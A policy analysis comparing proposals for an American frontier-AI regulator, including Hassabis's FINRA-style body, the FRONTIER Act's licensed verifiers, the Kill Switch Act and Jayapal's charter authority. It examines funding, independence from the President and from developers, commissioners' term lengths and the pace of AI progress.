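In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry and is usually funded by it. FINRA gets its authority from the SEC, which supervises it.

In Hassabis's version, as TechCentral describes it, developers would pay for the body. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The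 heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea.

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was partly meant to satisfy developers who had complained about improvised government action, such as the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would oversee companies that were not yet publicly traded.

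FINRA can draw its income from thousands of brokerage firms, while only a few companies develop frontier AI. Suppose a regulatory body in either industry costs $200 million a year. If 4,000 firms share the cost, each pays $50,000 on average, and the departure of one barely affects the budget. If five developers share it equally, each pays $40 million, and when one leaves, the body loses a fifth of its budget and access to the models it wanted to test. Developers could threaten to leave for as long as membership was voluntary.

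Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, makes a related objection. According to TechCentral, he believes comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring them carried penalties. When compliance is voluntary, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard."

The most detailed criticism comes from people who broadly accept the idea. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and were paid by the banks that issued them. FINRA tries to limit such influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which those members' own interests gradually shift the board away from the public's priorities.

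They see other difficulties that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its findings could be state secrets and so hard to publish. Allied governments may not accept the verdict of an American industry body. The science of testing frontier models is not yet settled, so a certificate could give more confidence than the evidence supports.

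Nguyen and colleagues would let industry money pay for shared testing equipment, but it should not influence the definition of a safe model. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the tests. Developers would commit money and models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators would have stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that the job would not become a route to working for a developer.

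Committing money and access together seems the most useful of these ideas, because a developer could threaten to withdraw either one. A contract would be weaker than a statute, though, since the body would have to sue one of its main funders to enforce it. The "neutral, non-industry money" also needs a source. If Congress provided it each year, a developer with friends on the spending committees could put pressure on the body through its budget, as Fannie Mae tried to do with OFHEO.

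### Licensed private regulators

Governments could also license several private regulators and let them compete. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. Governments would decide what outcomes they wanted, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested a voluntary version in 2025, in which certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, offered a similar bargain.

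The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a compulsory system of this kind. It would cover developers that in the past three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, far more than CAISI can. At least every six months, the verifier would send the same report to the developer and the government simultaneously, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

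Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write testing methods into law. Competing verifiers can improve their methods, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves poor.

But a developer would choose its own verifier, and might choose a lenient one. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $20 million a year. If a harsh report has a 30% chance of losing it one client, the expected loss is $6 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered by the government and leading it to revoke the verifier's licence, the verifier could lose all $60 million, so the expected loss is $3 million. The verifier is better off being lenient as long as the chance of losing its licence is below 10%.

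To address this, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, lets the government order extra assessments to check their findings, and has the Government Accountability Office report on their independence every year. However, it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, which removes one reason to be strict. If the government instead assigned a verifier to each developer, the verifier in the example would have no client to lose, and developers could still pay for the assessments through a levy.

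The power to grant and revoke licences would also give politicians a way to influence verifiers. A company that disliked a strict verifier could ask its friends in the administration to question the verifier's licence.

### The bills before Congress

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant those licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill establishes this post in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The bill authorises no budget for the office and no special power to hire experts, but gives it 180 days to write several sets of rules.

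An earlier, more generous draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and only after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which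 might discourage the kind of improvised action that Anthropic faced in June. But the government could still justify export controls on other grounds, such as foreign access to a model.

These limits protect developers from a Secretary who acts too readily, but little in the bill protects the public from one who does not act at all. Verifiers must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so a Secretary could not easily claim ignorance but could still do nothing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may be the only person willing to reveal a problem that both a developer and its verifier would rather hide.

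The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the department could order a shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. So it might not have covered the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which began during an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

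Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed the most ambitious body, a National AI Charter Authority modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a charter to operate, renewed every ten years, and charter fees would fund the authority. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

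Congress, rather than the authority, would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. This would keep the decision away from officials whom a President can dismiss, but it would also give every large developer a strong reason to court members of Congress, since its existence would depend on their votes. If firms already exert pressure mainly through elected politicians (premise 2 of the case for tenure), Congress seems the wrong body to make this decision.

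| | Sunstein's commission | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act | Jayapal's charter authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People in charge** | Five members, whom the President could probably dismiss | A private board, mostly independent experts | An Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, with no fixed term | A new federal authority, with Congress deciding on the largest companies |
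| **Money** | Possibly AI companies | AI companies | Developers pay verifiers, and no budget for the office | Charter fees |
| **Access to models** | Power to investigate and demand reports | Voluntary at first | Compulsory for verifiers of the largest developers | Compulsory testing of high-risk systems |
| **Staffing rules** | None proposed | A majority of the board independent of industry | Verifiers must be independent of the industry | State attorneys general advise the authority |
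| **Power to stop a release** | Emergency orders, and perhaps licensing | Only after testing becomes compulsory | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Approval before release, and shutdown orders |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan was rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu's bill was in the Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January. Jayapal had published a framework but not introduced a bill.

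Other proposals were still being prepared. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced plans for the SAFE AI Act, which would combine civil penalties with emergency power to stop dangerous models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising an older safety bill in the Senate. Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas should become law, according to an Associated Press article on WPXI's website.

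Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill restricting developers may also have to survive a veto. If every member votes and all the Democrats in the new Congress support the bill, overriding a veto would still require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has the most to lose from a regulator he can't control, so the safeguards that limit the President are probably the first that the bill's sponsors would have to give up in negotiations.

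### Independence from the President or from the firms

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal AI agency is the wrong goal. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) takes this as a warning. He argues that after *Slaughter*, every proposed regulator would ultimately answer to an official whom the President can fire at will. He includes the body proposed in the Treasury's plan, which he describes as answering to a Treasury official rather than the SEC.

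Gadinis would rather copy the way accountants set international standards. In 1973 professional bodies founded a committee that for decades worked like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it, independent of the industry that paid for it. Board members now work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but have no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use its standards.

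Under Gadinis's plan, a similar board would write requirements for frontier developers, and independent auditors would check whether developers met them. Many developers already publish safety frameworks and test results, but he observes that no independent party checks whether they followed their own procedures. California had just registered inspectors when he wrote, but he thought they lacked a written standard to inspect against.

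His argument is persuasive against plans that create an agency and assume it will be independent, but it doesn't show that an agency under the President would be useless. The SEC often acted independently without for-cause protection, and a public agency can compel a developer to hand over a model. Private auditors need somebody with public authority to make developers hire them and act on what they find.

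Auditors who depend on a few developers for their income also face the same temptation as the verifier with three clients. The accountants' club reformed because a public regulator refused to recognise it, not because its members wanted to give up control. For an AI standards board, that pressure would have to come from an agency that the President controls, or from foreign governments whose markets developers want to enter.

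Many campaigners oppose giving companies a leading role in setting standards. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to have the government set the standards and to require independent audits. The groups and Gadinis disagree about who should write the standards, but both want outsiders to check compliance.

Combining a private standards board with a government agency may be safer than relying on either alone. If the board wrote the standard and auditors published their findings, a President could still order the agency not to punish a company. But he could not easily change the test result, so he would have to protect the company openly.

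Protection from dismissal could also cover safety advisers inside AI companies, where *Slaughter* does not apply. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) examined the group that advised OpenAI's leaders on dangerous models. Those leaders chose the members, membership rotated every year, and nothing in the company's safety framework protected members from removal. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members have protection from dismissal, and that a separate fund pay for their work.

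This would help staff who discover a problem before any regulator could, but only if the board is willing to support them. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the board lost their seats. Caputo accepts that companies would still need outside regulation.

### Term length and the pace of AI

Even a perfectly independent commissioner may fall behind the technology. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 it had measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

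That is an increase of at least 270 times, or a doubling about every four and a half months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which mostly involve software, so the figures give only a rough idea of the pace. But a commissioner who started a seven-year term when GPT-4 came out would be little more than halfway through it in December 2026. Tests she had approved for a model capable of a few minutes' work might reveal little about one that can work alone for two days.

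Shorter terms would bring in people with newer knowledge, but would also let a President take control of a commission sooner. The figures below assume five seats with evenly spaced terms.

| Length of term | One term expires every | New president's appointees gain a majority after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
| 5 years | 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| 3 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 to 1.8 years |

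Even a three-year term would be too long to keep a commissioner's knowledge up to date. At the recent pace, the length of task a model can complete would double eight times in that period. A three-year term would also make her seek reappointment or another job more than twice as often as a seven-year term would. Any term short enough to keep her knowledge current would be far too short to give her security.

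It seems better for commissioners to have terms long enough to resist pressure, and for staff to supply current technical knowledge. Commissioners mainly need to judge evidence, weigh risks against benefits and refuse improper requests, and these skills become outdated more slowly than technical knowledge. A term of six or seven years still makes sense where courts will enforce protection from dismissal, such as in a US state or an EU country. But a long term could make a US federal commissioner without that protection more cautious.

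The case for a single term is also weaker in AI than elsewhere. In the earlier example, replacing a renewable term with a single one reduced the total pressure on a commissioner only if an industry job was worth less than $700,000 more to her than her other options. OpenAI's average stock award for 2025 alone was about twice that. A legislature that wants single terms for AI regulators should therefore combine them with a temporary ban on joining a developer afterwards, and pay former commissioners during the ban.

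Rapid progress in AI might make such a ban more effective. Within a year or two, a former commissioner's knowledge of unreleased models and of the regulator's tests would be much less useful to a developer, though her contacts would stay useful for longer. The same ban would harm technical staff more, since their skills could go out of date while they waited. A regulator might therefore have to pay them more or ban them only from working on matters they had handled.

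Technical staff also need to keep learning. A regulator could borrow engineers from developers for a year or two, but they would expect to return to the companies they had tested. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for a period of public service, as intelligence agencies do. Guaranteed access to models would also help, because evaluators learn by testing new models and lose that experience, as well as the test results, if developers can withhold them.

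Rules can fall behind AI progress more easily than people can. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to review its minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year. At the recent pace, the measured task length would grow about sixfold between reviews. The government must review the thresholds that decide which developers and models the Act covers only every two years, enough time for a fortyfold increase. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold for computing power but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Act might not cover those models until Congress changed it.

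A ten-year charter would be even slower. If Congress had granted one in December 2016, before any of today's large language models existed, it would only now be due for renewal. Jayapal's plan would partly make up for this by requiring separate approval of high-risk systems.

Fast progress also lets companies defeat a regulator without having anyone dismissed, because a developer that delays a decision for six months may have replaced the model by then. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well in emergencies, because an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and normally also covers modified versions of the same model. For ordinary rules, a regulator could set requirements for a developer's testing process and monitor it continuously, rather than start again with every model.

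### How each design handles the channels of capture

The table compares the designs with the main ways firms influence regulators, assuming Congress adopts each design roughly as its supporters describe it.

| Design | Pressure through politicians | Money | Information and access | Jobs and shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Exposed, since a promise not to dismiss members is unenforceable | Depends on whether Congress or a compulsory levy pays | Good, with powers to investigate and demand reports | Exposed without limits on later employment |
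| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Exposed, though vacancies would delay developers | Exposed if Congress sets the budget each year | Good if developers need approval to release a model | Exposed, because it would need many engineers with industry experience |
| Hassabis's standards body | Less exposed to direct dismissal, but the government could press its supervisor | Badly exposed while a few developers pay voluntarily | Weak until testing becomes compulsory | Partly covered by the independent majority on its board |
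| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Exposed through licences and the Commerce Secretary's control of stop orders | Exposed, because developers choose and pay their verifiers | Good for the largest developers | Partly covered by independence rules |
| Jayapal's charter authority | Badly exposed, because Congress would vote on the largest companies | Fairly secure if fees are compulsory and the authority can spend them freely | Good, with compulsory testing of high-risk systems | Depends on rules for the authority's own staff |
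| Gadinis's standards board and auditors | Less exposed, except when an agency has to enforce the findings | Board members protected by a separate foundation, but auditors exposed if developers hire them | Depends on a legal duty to cooperate | Board members covered by full-time posts, but auditors exposed |
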